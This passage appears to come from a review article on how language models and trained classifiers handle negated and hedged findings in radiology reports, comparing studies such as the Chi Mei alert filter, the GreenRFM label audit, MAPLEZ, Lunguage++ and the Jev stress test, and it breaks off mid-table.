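The paper gives no precision for individual models, but a reader can estimate it from F1 and recall. GPT-5.3 Chat masked 98.8% of the 982 words in negated sentences, 97.2% of the 169 in telegraphic denials and 92.6% of the 9 in irrelevant speculation. That is about 1,143 of 1,160 words, which leaves 17 false alerts. F1 is 2 × 1,143 / (2 × 1,143 + 17 + wrongly masked words), so an F1 of 0.974 means the model wrongly masked about 44 words that described findings. The last two columns below use the same calculation and are approximate because the published scores are averages over three runs.

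| System | F1 | Recall, sentences | Recall, telegraphic | False alerts left | Real findings masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 17 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 | 57 | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.937 | 61 | 54 |
| BERT, human labels | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.968 | 11 | 24 |
| BERT, GPT-5.3 Chat labels | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.661 | 71 | 46 |

"Real findings" here includes hedged ones that the hospital wants reported. The counts are of individual words, so if a report names the same fracture twice and the model masks only one mention, the other could still trigger an alert.

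GPT-5.3 Chat and Gemma 4 masked about the same number of real findings and differed almost entirely in false alerts. More than half of Gemma 4's false alerts came from telegraphic denials, and it missed about 31 of the 169 denials of this kind. The two models would have scored about the same on a test limited to words that deserved an alert.

Without a filter, the same reports would produce 1,160 false alerts. GPT-5.3 Chat removes all but 17 of them, but it also hides about 44 mentions that should have caused an alert, which is at most 4% of such mentions. Whether a hospital should accept that depends on how clinicians use the alerts. If they already read every report in full, losing a highlight does little harm, but Weng and colleagues cite a survey in which only 55.7% of clinicians read the whole report thoroughly. The trained BERT model hides fewer of these mentions, about 24, and also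 produces fewer false alerts.

### When a small model learns from a large one

GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost about $21.80 to process the 1,200 test reports, while a trained ALBERT model took 57 seconds and cost about a cent. The difference is large for a hospital with millions of archived reports, but the researchers estimated that labelling 4,200 training reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours.

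Knowledge distillation is a way to avoid both costs. A large "teacher" model labels the training reports, and a small "student" model learns from those labels, as CheX-GPT learned from GPT-4. The Chi Mei team trained student models on labels from each of the three language models.

The students' F1 was on average 0.022 below that of models trained on human labels when both had at least 1,260 reports, and 0.042 below when both had 840 or fewer. BERT scored 0.962 when trained on labels from Gemma 4 and 0.949 when trained on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat, although GPT-5.3 Chat was the stronger teacher. Across all the students, differences between teachers were not significant.

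BERT with GPT-5.3 Chat's labels reached an F1 of 0.949, but it recalled only 66.1% of telegraphic denials such as "(–) Metastasis", compared with 99.0% of negated sentences. It left about 57 words in these denials visible, and they make up four-fifths of its false alerts. Telegraphic denials are only about 15% of the negated words in the test set, so missing them lowers the overall score only a little. The same model would do noticeably worse at a hospital where radiologists fill in more checklists.

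GPT-5.3 Chat itself recalled 97.2% of telegraphic denials, so its student BERT did not simply inherit this weakness. Two other models trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels, ALBERT and Bio_ClinicalBERT, recalled 93.7% and 91.9%. BERT can learn to recognize these denials, since it recalled 96.8% when trained on human labels. It also did badly with Qwen3.6-Plus's labels (69.0%), so it may be unusually sensitive to small flaws in machine-made labels. The researchers suggest label noise, the loss of information about the teacher's confidence and chance variation in training as possible causes, but did not test them.

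A review of one ALBERT student of GPT-5.3 Chat provides better evidence of inheritance. The researchers chose ALBERT because its score dropped the least when it was trained on machine labels (0.972, against 0.977 with human labels), and they looked at one of three training runs. They found 29 words, in 22 reports, that the human-trained ALBERT classified correctly and the student got wrong.

- In 13 cases (45%), GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake.
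- In 11 cases, only the student masked a word that should have stayed visible.
- In 4 cases, only the student missed a telegraphic denial, and in 1 it missed an ordinary negated sentence.

By the estimates above, GPT-5.3 Chat was wrong on about 61 words in the whole test set, or under 3%. If its mistakes were unrelated to the student's, fewer than one of the 29 should have matched. The human-trained ALBERT got all 13 right, so that type of model could handle the wording. The student is therefore more likely to have copied the teacher's habits than to have independently misread the same difficult phrases. It never saw the teacher's answers on the test reports, so it would have picked up a general tendency to misread certain phrases.

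By the same rough arithmetic, these 29 are fewer than half of the student's errors, because the review left out words that the human-trained model also got wrong. The 11 masking errors that only the student made are more worrying for an alert system. The student did not copy them from the teacher, so correcting the teacher's labels might not remove them.

### What the hospital counted as a reason to alert

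The Chi Mei scheme has two classes. One contains asserted findings and most hedged ones, and the other contains denials and speculation that the researchers judged irrelevant. "Rt parietal lobe acute infarct cannot be excluded" and "R/O pneumonia" are therefore in the same class as definite findings. This suits an alert system, since a clinician should hear about a possible stroke. But as on MIMIC-500, a model loses no points for failing to distinguish a suspected infarct from a certain one.

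The rule is hard to apply because the same words can fall into either class. Weng and colleagues put "Liver tumor cannot be excluded by noncontrast CT" in the irrelevant class, reasoning that the doubt comes from the type of scan and not from anything the radiologist saw. Some hospitals might still want an alert in that case, since the patient may need a better scan. A suggested further test "to exclude small branch embolism" is irrelevant if the radiologist reported no sign of an embolism in the previous sentence, but it is a reason to alert if that sentence described a suspicious gap in an artery. A program that reads one sentence at a time can't make this distinction.

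Only 9 of the 1,160 keywords in the 2026 test set were irrelevant speculation, so each one accounts for 11 percentage points of recall. Scores for this category ranged from 0.519 to 1.000, but they cannot support a ranking of the models. Negation within a word, as in "nontumoral", did not occur among the test keywords.

The annotators agreed closely, with a word-level kappa of 0.957 on 1,000 reports. That figure mainly reflects ordinary denials, because irrelevant speculation made up about 1% of the marked passages. Both annotators followed guidelines from the same hospital. All the reports came from its three branches, and nobody has yet tested the trained models elsewhere. Removing patients who appeared in both training and test reports changed F1 only slightly, by −0.002 to 0.006.

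Researchers with a different purpose may treat uncertain findings the opposite way. In *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports* (2026), a language model read reports on patients who had received targeted radiotherapy and could answer "Maybe". For cancer that had grown near the treated area, counting "Maybe" as "No" found every true case. Counting it as "Yes" only added false positives, because the model tended towards progression when the wording was ambiguous. If Chi Mei used the "No" rule, its system would send no alert for any infarct reported with hedged wording.

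### Critical findings with a separate "equivocal" group

Another way to handle doubt is to give it a category of its own. A team led by Ish Talati of Stanford University did this in a study of urgent findings, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2025. Carey, in *General-purpose LLMs can be used to track true critical findings*, describes the three groups:

- "True" critical findings are new or getting worse.
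- "Known or expected" findings are unchanged or improving.
- "Equivocal" findings are ones that the report treats as suspicious but not definite.

The "known" group matters to an alert system because a clinician who has been treating a haemorrhage for a week doesn't need to be paged about it. The Chi Mei scheme has no such group, and "unchanged fracture" is treated as a reason to alert.

Talati's team searched a Boston collection of intensive care reports for 210 terms related to critical findings, then chose 252 reports that covered all three groups and included some with no critical finding. Even those had matched a search term, so many of them probably denied the finding. The team used 125 reports for the main test and 180 chest X-ray reports from Stanford as an outside test. It tested two models from 2023, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B, using prompts with five worked examples.

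| Test set and group | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall | Mistral-7B: precision | Mistral-7B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, true | 90.1% | 86.9% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Main, known | 80.9% | 85.0% | 34.1% | 70.0% |
| Main, equivocal | 80.5% | 94.3% | 41.3% | 74.3% |
| Stanford, true | 82.6% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 93.1% |
| Stanford, known | 76.9% | 71.4% | 33.3% | 92.9% |
| Stanford, equivocal | 70.8% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 80.0% |

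Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) gives the scores for true findings only. On the Stanford reports, those scores make Mistral-7B look like a reasonable substitute for GPT-4, with recall five points lower and precision less than eight points lower. For equivocal findings, recall again differed by five points, but the gap in precision was much larger, and about two-thirds of the findings that Mistral-7B listed as equivocal did not belong in that group.

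Mistral-7B would even have ranked ahead of GPT-4 on recall of known findings. The percentages imply that it found 13 of the 14 known findings in the Stanford reports, while GPT-4 found 10. But 26 of the 39 entries on Mistral-7B's list were wrong, compared with 3 of the 13 on GPT-4's. With only 14 known findings, each one changes recall by about seven percentage points, so the difference in recall is weak evidence about either model. The difference in false entries is much harder to attribute to chance.

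Talati's team had tuned the prompt for GPT-4, which probably widened the gap. The published scores also combine different kinds of false entry. Listing a denied haemorrhage as equivocal lowers precision in the same way as putting a definite haemorrhage in the wrong group. The first error would send a clinician to a patient who has no bleeding, while the second only understates a real emergency.

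## Hedged findings: an expert audit of 565 labels

Studies that score hedged findings separately usually report low scores for them, but many include only a few hedged cases and test older models. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *GreenRFM*. They trained an image model on CT scans, using labels that a language model had extracted from the reports. A radiologist then re-read 565 of the labels, a sample chosen to include many denials and hedges.

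Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance, read about 25,500 abdominal CT reports from a public collection called Merlin and labelled each one for 30 findings, such as gallstones, appendicitis and ascites (fluid in the abdomen). The prompt asked for 1 if the finding was explicitly present, 0 if the report ruled it out, and −1 if the report was "ambiguous, uncertain, or lacks information". Hedged and unmentioned findings therefore share one label, which affects how to interpret almost all the results.

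### How Li and colleagues chose the labels

Easy cases would have dominated a random sample, so Li and colleagues first sorted 115,076 finding-sentence pairs by the kind of wording around the finding, such as negation, hedging or medical history. They then picked up to eight labels of 1, six of 0 and six of −1 for each of the 30 findings. They used a label only if the report contained a sentence with the finding's name or a related keyword. The radiologist saw that sentence and its neighbours, three sentences at most, and marked the finding as present, absent or uncertain.

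Nearly every case in the audit is therefore a mention, and the absent ones are hard negatives. Doubao read the whole report and the radiologist read an excerpt, so some disagreements may come from text the radiologist never saw. With only one radiologist, the audit can't measure how often two would disagree. The quotas fixed the mix of labels, so the overall accuracy doesn't describe the full collection. The accuracy within each Doubao label is a safer figure.

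| Radiologist's label | Doubao: present | Doubao: absent | Doubao: uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 233 | 25 | 82 | 340 |
| Absent | 3 | 132 | 36 | 171 |
| Uncertain | 4 | 11 | 39 | 54 |
| Total | 240 | 168 | 157 | 565 |

### Two scores from the same labels

Doubao and the radiologist agreed on 404 of the 565 labels (71.5%), with a kappa of 0.546. Li and colleagues also recalculated both figures after excluding every label that either Doubao or the radiologist had marked uncertain. On the remaining 393 labels, agreement was 92.9% and kappa was 0.848.

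The higher figures overstate Doubao's performance. They leave out 172 labels, but the radiologist considered only 54 of those uncertain. In the other 118, the radiologist saw a clear answer and Doubao didn't give one. Doubao's recall on present findings is 90.3% if those 118 are dropped and 68.5% (233 of 340) if they count as misses.

Doubao's "present" labels were right 97% of the time. Its 168 "absent" labels were right 79% of the time, and the radiologist considered the finding present for 25 of them. Its "uncertain" labels were right only 25% of the time, and its F1 on that class was 0.37.

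Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Doubao's labels with Merlin's official labels. Kappa was 0.94 when they excluded the −1 labels, 0.43 when they counted them as absent, and 0.10 when −1 had to match −1. Judged by the first figure alone, the two sets of labels would look nearly identical.

### Denials and hedges

In the audit, 289 labels came from sentences with negative wording. Doubao made two "hard" false positives on these (0.7%), meaning that it labelled a finding present when the radiologist had marked it absent. The rate on actual denials must be a little higher, because the radiologist marked only 171 findings absent in the whole audit, so at least 118 of the 289 labels came from sentences that denied something else or only part of the finding. But even all three of the audit's hard false positives would be only 1.8% of the 171 absent findings. This is strong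 evidence that a recent language model rarely turns a plain denial into a finding.

A model can also apply a "no" too widely and mark a present finding as absent, which a count of false positives doesn't capture. Doubao marked 25 present findings as absent. Some of these errors probably came from applying a "no" too widely, since one of the rules that Li and colleagues later wrote to correct Doubao's mistakes concerns the scope of negation.

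Doubao did worse on hedged sentences, agreeing with the radiologist on 61 of 96 labels (63.5%), compared with 82.4% for sentences about a patient's history. Only 21 of the 35 errors were "conservative", meaning that Doubao answered "uncertain" when the radiologist saw a definite answer, although Li and colleagues describe the failures as almost exclusively of this kind. One other error was a hard false positive. In the remaining 13, Doubao must have either given a definite label to a finding that the radiologist thought uncertain or marked a present finding as absent.

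Hedging is a larger problem than plain negation in this audit, but 126 of the 161 errors occurred outside the hedged sentences, where agreement was still only 73%. Different readings of −1 probably account for many of these errors. Li and colleagues give the example of a report, with no hedging, that names a renal cyst. A cyst appears on CT as a dark area in the kidney, or renal hypodensity, and "renal hypodensities" was a separate item on the list. The radiologist therefore marked it present, but Doubao answered −1 because the report never described the dark area itself.

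### Claude Opus 4.7 and six added rules

Li and colleagues then tested whether a different model or a better prompt would reduce the errors. They gave the same 565 cases to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, first with the original prompt and then with six extra rules they wrote after studying Doubao's mistakes.

| System | Three-class agreement | Three-class kappa | F1, uncertain labels excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
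| Doubao | 71.5% | 0.546 | 0.943 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original prompt | 78.0% | 0.654 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, six added rules | 91.7% | 0.844 | 0.985 |

The rules cut Claude's disagreements with the radiologist from about 124 to about 47. F1 on present and absent findings rose by only 0.003, so a test that left out the uncertain cases would have missed nearly all the improvement.

The kappa of 0.844 is probably higher than it would be on new reports, because the rules were based on errors in the same 565 labels. Only a test on reports not used to write the rules could show how much of the gain is real. The comparison between the two models is also rough, since the make-up of the sample depends on Doubao's labels.

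The rules cover the scope of negation, findings after surgery and findings that have resolved. Chronic or stable findings count as present, and omitted findings get −1. The remaining rule in Li and colleagues' summary maps hedges to 1, the label for "present". This fits the radiologist's habits, since only 54 labels were "uncertain" although 96 came from hedged sentences. So part of the gain comes from telling Claude how this radiologist counts hedges. A hospital that wants to separate suspected from confirmed findings would need a different rule, and couldn't assume that the model would follow it equally well.

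### Do uncertain labels matter for training?

Li and colleagues used the labels to train an image model, so they also tested whether how they treated −1 labels changed the result. They trained the model in five ways and measured AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also measured specificity at the threshold where the model caught 95% of cases.

| Treatment of −1 labels in training | AUROC | Specificity at 95% recall |
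|---|---|---|
| Count as absent, with 0.3 of the usual weight | 0.871 | 0.527 |
| Place between absent and present on a ranked scale | 0.866 | 0.516 |
| Ignore | 0.863 | 0.513 |
| Treat as a third class | 0.862 | 0.522 |
| Count as 50% likely | 0.860 | 0.455 |

The AUROC values are within about one point of each other, and their confidence intervals overlap. The last column suggests that the choice still matters somewhat, because the model that learned to treat −1 as a 50/50 chance would wrongly flag about 55% of scans without the finding, compared with 47% to 49% for the other four.

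None of the five treatments counts −1 as present. Li and colleagues tried that in a separate experiment where they deliberately corrupted the training labels. The AUROC was 0.856 with clean labels, 0.828 when they changed every −1 to absent, and 0.785 when they changed every −1 to present.

That difference makes sense if most −1 labels belong to unmentioned findings. Li and colleagues don't give the breakdown for Merlin, but when they labelled abdominal CT reports from a hospital in Anhui with the same prompt, 65% had −1 for free air in the abdomen. Radiologists leave free air out of a report when they see none, and they don't hedge about it in two-thirds of their patients. An omitted finding is usually absent, so counting it as absent does little harm and counting it as present does more. The five-way comparison therefore gives evidence mainly about omitted findings and little about hedged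 ones.

In a second training stage, the model learned to match each scan with its report. Scores after that stage are an even weaker guide to label quality. When Li and colleagues swapped all "present" and "absent" labels, AUROC fell to 0.135 after the first stage but was 0.826 after the second, close to the 0.835 for clean labels. The model presumably recovered the information from the reports.

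### Arm X-rays and a very small number of hedges

*Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* is a cleaner test because its "uncertain" label covered only hedged findings. The researchers asked GPT-4o to fill in a form of 25 to 29 items for each German report on a collarbone, elbow or thumb X-ray. The prompt listed examples of hedging words in English and German.

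GPT-4o got 98% to 99% of the labels right but was much worse at detecting hedges. The table gives the number of reports in which people found at least one uncertain label.

| Body part and hospital | Reports with a hedge | GPT-4o found |
|---|---|---|
| Collarbone, Aachen | 9 | 2 |
| Elbow, Aachen | 78 | 48 |
| Thumb, Aachen | 38 | 21 |
| Collarbone, Cologne | 16 | 10 |
| Elbow, Cologne | 49 | 26 |
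| Thumb, Cologne | 48 | 40 |
| All | 238 | 147 |

GPT-4o therefore missed 38% of the hedged reports but still got more than 98% of the labels right. This is possible because the form lists more than two dozen findings, of which radiologists hedge about very few and most are plainly absent.

The researchers then trained two versions of each image model, an "inclusive" one that counted every uncertain label as present and an "exclusive" one that counted it as absent. On the Aachen test images, the inclusive and exclusive versions had average AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81 for the collarbone, 0.80 and 0.80 for the elbow, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the thumb. The difference was not significant for any finding.

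The inclusive and exclusive models could hardly have differed, because they learned from labels that were 99.5% identical. The training and validation sets contained 765 uncertain labels out of what rough arithmetic puts at about 151,000. Hedges that GPT-4o missed couldn't create a difference either, because both models received the same definite label for them. The Aachen researchers acknowledge that limited statistical power may explain the lack of a difference.

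The researchers used later scans of the same patients to settle each hedged finding as present or absent, so the test sets contained no uncertain labels. This is a good way to test an image model, because it compares the model's output with what the patient turned out to have. But the 98% to 99% accuracy doesn't show how well GPT-4o labels findings that should stay uncertain.

The effect may depend on how often radiologists hedge about a finding. The Aachen researchers point out that Irvin and colleagues, who trained chest X-ray models on the CheXpert labels, found no significant difference between the two treatments except for atelectasis. In the 1,473 Boston reports that Rabaey and colleagues used, radiologists hedged 38% of their mentions of atelectasis, compared with 1% for pneumothorax.

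### MAPLEZ: separating doubt from silence

A labeler can avoid some of these problems by recording doubt in more detail. Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024), in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models*, describe MAPLEZ, a set of prompts for a language model that hospitals can run on their own computers. For each finding, the model answers a series of short questions, and its answers lead to one of five labels:

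- "Present"
- "Absent"
- "Not mentioned"
- "Uncertain", when the radiologist expresses doubt about the finding
- "Stable", when the radiologist compares the finding with an earlier X-ray without stating whether it is there

The CheXpert labeler puts "heart size is stable" and "possible cardiomegaly" in the same category, although the first phrase leaves only the reader in doubt and the second expresses the radiologist's own doubt. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues separated the two kinds of doubt so that people training image models could handle them differently.

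MAPLEZ also gives each finding a probability from 0% to 100%. The researchers compared these probabilities with those of other radiologists, who had looked at 506 chest X-rays and chosen from a scale of likelihoods on which "possibly" meant about 50%, "suspicious for" or "probably" about 75%, and "consistent with" over 90%. MAPLEZ's probabilities differed from the radiologists' by 21.9 percentage points on average, compared with 25.2 for a rule-based labeler that converts phrases to probabilities with a fixed table.

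Much of the 22-point average error probably has nothing to do with language. One radiologist wrote the report and another judged the image, and they may have disagreed about what the X-ray showed. The test can't distinguish such a disagreement from a misread hedge. MAPLEZ's error was lower than that of radiologists who assigned probabilities to the same images.

MAPLEZ's F1 scores also don't show whether it can tell hedged findings from definite ones, because the researchers counted "uncertain" as present and "stable" as absent when calculating them. A labeler that treated every hedged finding as definite would have scored no lower. When the researchers reviewed 20 of MAPLEZ's errors on lung oedema, they found that phrases such as "less likely" and "minimal if any" had contributed to missed cases.

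The training results suggest that recording uncertainty can help a little. The researchers trained one image model on MAPLEZ's probabilities and another on its categories, then tested both on images that radiologists had labelled directly. The weighted average AUROC was 0.923 with probabilities and 0.919 with categories, a small but statistically significant difference. The scores were 0.842 and 0.834 for pneumonia, which radiologists often hedge about, and 0.940 and 0.937 for pneumothorax, which they seldom hedge about. The unweighted average over findings showed no significant gain.

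Leaving out the "stable" cases also helped slightly. The weighted AUROC was 0.923 without them and 0.918 when the researchers gave them a probability of 50%. As with the Merlin labels, a probability of 50% seems to be a poor way to label an unknown answer.

Hedged labels in training data have a small effect where researchers have been able to measure one. Errors in the labels used to test an image model, however, change its score directly.

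### How sure is "likely"?

MAPLEZ's probabilities depend on how a language model interprets each phrase, and people disagree about what the phrases mean. Jeong and colleagues treat "consistent with atelectasis" and "likely represents atelectasis" as expressing the same level of doubt, but "consistent with" is the strongest category on the scale that radiologists used for the 506 X-rays.

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorts clinical wording into five levels, with the help of a linguist and a clinician: certainly absent, "probable", "possible", "indeterminate" and "non-asserted", which covers things the writer only wants to check. It puts "concerning for" in the "probable" level and "concern for" in the "non-asserted" level. That distinction is reasonable, since "concern for pneumonia" often gives the reason for a scan, but a labeler would need to know the convention to reproduce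 it.

Du and colleagues used the levels to test whether language models preserve a doctor's uncertainty when they rewrite a text. They asked gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise clinical documents for other doctors or rewrite them for patients. Unless the prompt told them to preserve uncertainty, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite ones. An explicit instruction reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. When asked directly to identify the levels, the models were moderately accurate and had difficulty telling neighbouring levels apart.

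Some of those failures may be errors in the benchmark. Du and colleagues used rules to extract the 9,184 marked phrases, and two reviewers who checked 891 of them found 82% correct on average. Still, an 18% error rate would not explain why so many of the changes were towards certainty. If a hospital runs a classifier on machine-written summaries instead of the original reports, many of the hedges may already be missing.

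### Ranking 42 hedging phrases

Rabaey and colleagues tried to put hedging phrases on a single scale. Earlier researchers had asked doctors to give each phrase a probability, but the answers varied widely. Rabaey and colleagues instead asked an easier question: which of two sentences sounds more certain? The result is Lunguage++, a version of their chest X-ray dataset in which each hedged finding has a probability.

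The researchers used Google's Gemini to pick out the words that expressed doubt in the dataset's 2,066 hedged findings. They paired each of the 42 phrases that appeared at least ten times with each of the others, making 861 pairs, and drew ten pairs of example sentences for each. They replaced the name of the finding with a placeholder so that a model couldn't be swayed by how common the disease is. Four language models judged which sentence in each pair was closer to "certainly present", making 34,440 judgements.

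TrueSkill, a method for ranking players of competitive games, turned the judgements into scores. A phrase gains points when it wins a comparison, and more if the win was unexpected. "Most likely" scored highest, at 43.44, and "less likely" scored lowest, at 7.07.

Two radiologists then read ten sentences with each of these two phrases and estimated how likely the finding was. Their averages were 0.839 for "most likely" and 0.170 for "less likely". Those two points fix an S-shaped curve that converts any score into a probability:

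p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 × (score − 24.89)))

The score for "most likely" is 18.55 above the midpoint of 24.89. Multiplying 18.55 by 0.089 gives 1.65, e^(−1.65) is 0.192, and 1 / 1.192 is 0.839, which is the radiologists' figure.

The invented chest X-ray report includes the sentence "Right lower lobe opacity, possibly pneumonia". The method scores the whole sentence because the words around "possibly" can change its meaning. For example, "probably pneumonia given patient history" is not quite the same claim as "probably pneumonia". The sentence starts with a score of 25 and is compared with example sentences for phrases of similar rank. Its score rises when the models judge it more certain than the example and falls when they judge it less certain. The comparisons stop when its rank has stayed the same for ten rounds, or after 100 rounds. If the final score were 28, the formula would give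 a probability of 0.57. Processing the whole dataset cost about $92, or 4.5 cents per finding.

Six doctors checked the ranking on 50 pairs of phrases. On average, they agreed with it on 78% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 66% for one general practitioner to 86% for a specialist in internal medicine.

A single "uncertain" label can cover very different probabilities. For hedged mentions of pneumonia, the probabilities ranged from 0.10 to 0.87, with an average of 0.42. Counting every hedged pneumonia as positive in a benchmark, as Gu and colleagues did, puts a finding the radiologist thought unlikely in the same class as one the radiologist almost asserted.

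Both ends of the scale depend on the judgement of only two radiologists. The scale also measures how certain a phrase sounds to a reader, not how often the patient turns out to have the disease.

### What happened to patients with hedged reports

One study of a different disease does include outcomes. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) followed 983 adults who had a CT scan for suspected appendicitis at a Bangkok hospital. A radiologist who did not know the outcomes sorted the reports by the wording of the impression.

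| Category | Examples of wording | Reports | Had appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | "normal appendix", "no evidence of appendicitis" | 479 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Indeterminate | "cannot be excluded", "possible", "probable", "less likely" | 152 | 54 (35.5%) |
| Positive | "likely", "suggestive for", "consistent with" | 352 | 335 (95.2%) |

Reports that denied or asserted appendicitis were reliable, even though the positive group included "likely". But counting all 152 hedged reports as appendicitis would be wrong for 98 patients, and counting them all as normal would be wrong for 54, so "uncertain" was the only label that fitted the evidence at this hospital.

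Two other radiologists then read the full text of the 152 hedged reports, but not the scans, to judge what the original radiologist had meant. They reclassified 33 of the reports as negative, and only one of those patients had appendicitis. In one example, the radiologist had written that appendicitis "cannot be excluded" about a borderline appendix, and both readers took the whole report to mean that the appendix was normal. A fixed list of phrases would keep all 33 in the uncertain group. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* makes the same criticism of fixed lists and uses a trained language model to grade certainty instead.

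The 35.5% figure won't carry over to other findings or hospitals. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues also excluded some of the least certain reports, those in which the radiologist could not see the appendix. They put "probable" in the indeterminate group and "likely" in the positive one, whereas Du and colleagues put both words in their "probable" level.

### Findings that the radiologist leaves out

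A hedge shows that the radiologist was in doubt, but when a report doesn't mention a finding, the radiologist may have looked and seen nothing, or may have seen it and thought it too obvious to write down. Rabaey and colleagues call this "implicit uncertainty", although the radiologist may have had no doubt.

They tried to fill in some of the missing findings. Radiologists and an oncologist helped draw up diagrams for 14 common diagnoses, showing which signs usually accompany each one on a chest X-ray. They included a sign only if they expected to see it in more than 80% of cases. The diagram for congestive heart failure links it to an enlarged heart and pulmonary oedema, oedema to consolidation, and consolidation to an opacity. If a report mentions only heart failure, the program adds the other findings as present.

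This added 4,761 findings to the original 14,049, an increase of about a third. The report contradicted an added finding outright in only 107 cases. For example, a report might state that a patient's oedema had resolved, while the heart failure diagram added oedema as a finding. The researchers kept the radiologist's version in these cases.

The method gives each added finding the same probability as the diagnosis, which Rabaey and colleagues recognise as a simplification. If a radiologist calls heart failure "probable" and the method gives it 0.8, the added finding of an enlarged heart also gets 0.8. But if only 80% of patients with heart failure have an enlarged heart, the diagnosis alone supports a probability of 0.64. The true figure could be higher, because hearts can be enlarged for other reasons.

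The program adds no findings for denied diagnoses, because pneumonia implies an opacity but "no pneumonia" doesn't imply that there is no opacity. It also can't add a missing finding that no diagnosis in the report implies.

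## Tests built from matched and constructed statements

Even with quotas, Li and colleagues' audit of real reports contained few hedged findings. Testers can avoid that shortage by writing the sentences themselves. In a matched-pair test, they take a statement whose status they know, change only the words that set the status, and check whether the classifier's answer changes to match. This lets them trace a wrong answer to the words they changed.

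### One finding in five versions

Here is an invented set for pleural effusion.

| Version | Sentence | Correct status of the effusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "There is a small left pleural effusion." | Present |
| 2 | "There is no left pleural effusion." | Negated |
| 3 | "A small left pleural effusion cannot be excluded." | Hedged |
| 4 | "The small left pleural effusion has resolved." | Historical, or negated if the scheme has no such status |
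| 5 | "There is a small left pneumothorax." | Unmentioned |

Classifiers take whole reports as input, so the tester should put each sentence into the same full report and must also check for other mentions of the same finding. The invented report on the patient with fever and cough mentions the effusion in both the findings and the impression, so changing only one would make the report contradict itself.

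Different classifiers fail on different versions. A word search labels the effusion as present in the first four versions and as unmentioned in the fifth. A classifier that treats every hedge as a denial gets only the third version wrong. The CheXpert labeler, which had no rule for "resolved", would probably fail on the fourth.

The word search gets two of the five sentences right, or 40%. If a set passes only when all five answers are right, the word search scores zero. Under the same rule, even a classifier that labels 90% of sentences correctly would pass about 59% of sets if its errors fell at random, and 50% if they all fell on the hedged version.

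Testers can also change the wording while keeping the finding's status the same. "No left pleural effusion", "left pleural effusion is absent" and "no evidence of left pleural effusion" should all get the same label. Without this check, a classifier that has learned only one phrasing could pass.

### The Jev stress test

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, ran a small test of this kind in September. Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a fixed list of answers and gives each one a probability. The researchers wanted to use it to check machine-written radiology reports against reports by doctors. Given one statement and one report, Jev decides whether the report supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it. For the statement "left pleural effusion", those answers correspond to present, negated and unmentioned, and there is no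 answer for a hedged finding.

The stress test had 131 constructed items, covering nine forms of negation, uncertainty and clinical detail, such as which side of the body a finding is on. Jev gave the expected answer on 125 of them (95.4%). The researchers then reviewed the errors, corrected the expected answers for three items about medical devices, and simplified one item that combined several claims. Jev's score rose to 129 (98.5%).

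The corrections look reasonable, since a device that a report never mentions should count as "not addressed". But Huang and colleagues made them after seeing Jev's answers, and a review that starts from Jev's errors misses any items where Jev agreed with a wrong answer key. The original 125 is therefore the safer figure.

One of the two remaining errors involved a double negative. The report described a left pleural effusion, and the statement was "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion." Jev answered "contradicted". This error matters little in practice, because few radiologists would write such a sentence and it does not strictly assert an effusion.

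The second error is more realistic. Jev classified "No acute osseous abnormality" in a chest report as contradicting a statement about a fracture of the femur (thigh bone). The phrase covers only the bones on the X-ray, and a chest X-ray doesn't show the femur, so the correct answer was "not addressed". GPT-4 interpreted "No acute cardiopulmonary process" similarly broadly.

On the revised items, Jev was correct on all 22 direct denials, all 16 uncertainty items and all 15 items about left and right. These samples are small, so a model that gets 22 out of 22 could still have a true error rate of up to about 13% on similar items (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

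Jev did less well in a larger experiment in the same paper. Huang and colleagues used ReXErr, a collection of sentences from Boston chest X-ray reports into which its creators had inserted errors. In 1,398 of the sentences, the error was a false denial of a finding that the original report described as present. Jev caught 91.9% of them at the usual threshold. A model with that catch rate would still catch 22 out of 22 false denials about 15% of the time. Some of the misses may come from faulty edits, since the researchers did not check every edit by hand.

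ReXErr also contains typos, repeated phrases and words swapped for others that sound alike. These edits mostly don't change the meaning, and they mostly didn't affect Jev's answers. When the researchers scored all the edits together, an older open model had a slightly higher AUROC than Jev (0.897 against 0.890). When they scored only the factual errors, Jev was ahead (0.968 against 0.961). The two kinds of edit need separate scores, because a good classifier should change its answer when an edit introduces a factual error but not when the meaning stays the same.

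### When one of the options is a denial

*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) tests vision-language models, which take both images and text. It directly compares a positive-only test with one that includes a negated option.

In the main test, the model looks at a chest X-ray and picks the finding that is present, given three options such as "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis". If the X-ray shows consolidation, a model that picks "No consolidation" has named the right finding but reversed its status. The positive-only control keeps the question and the correct answer, but both wrong options are positive findings that the X-ray doesn't show. The table covers the 210 questions for which the researchers could build both versions.

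| Model | Accuracy with a negated option | Accuracy on the positive-only control | Chose the negated option |
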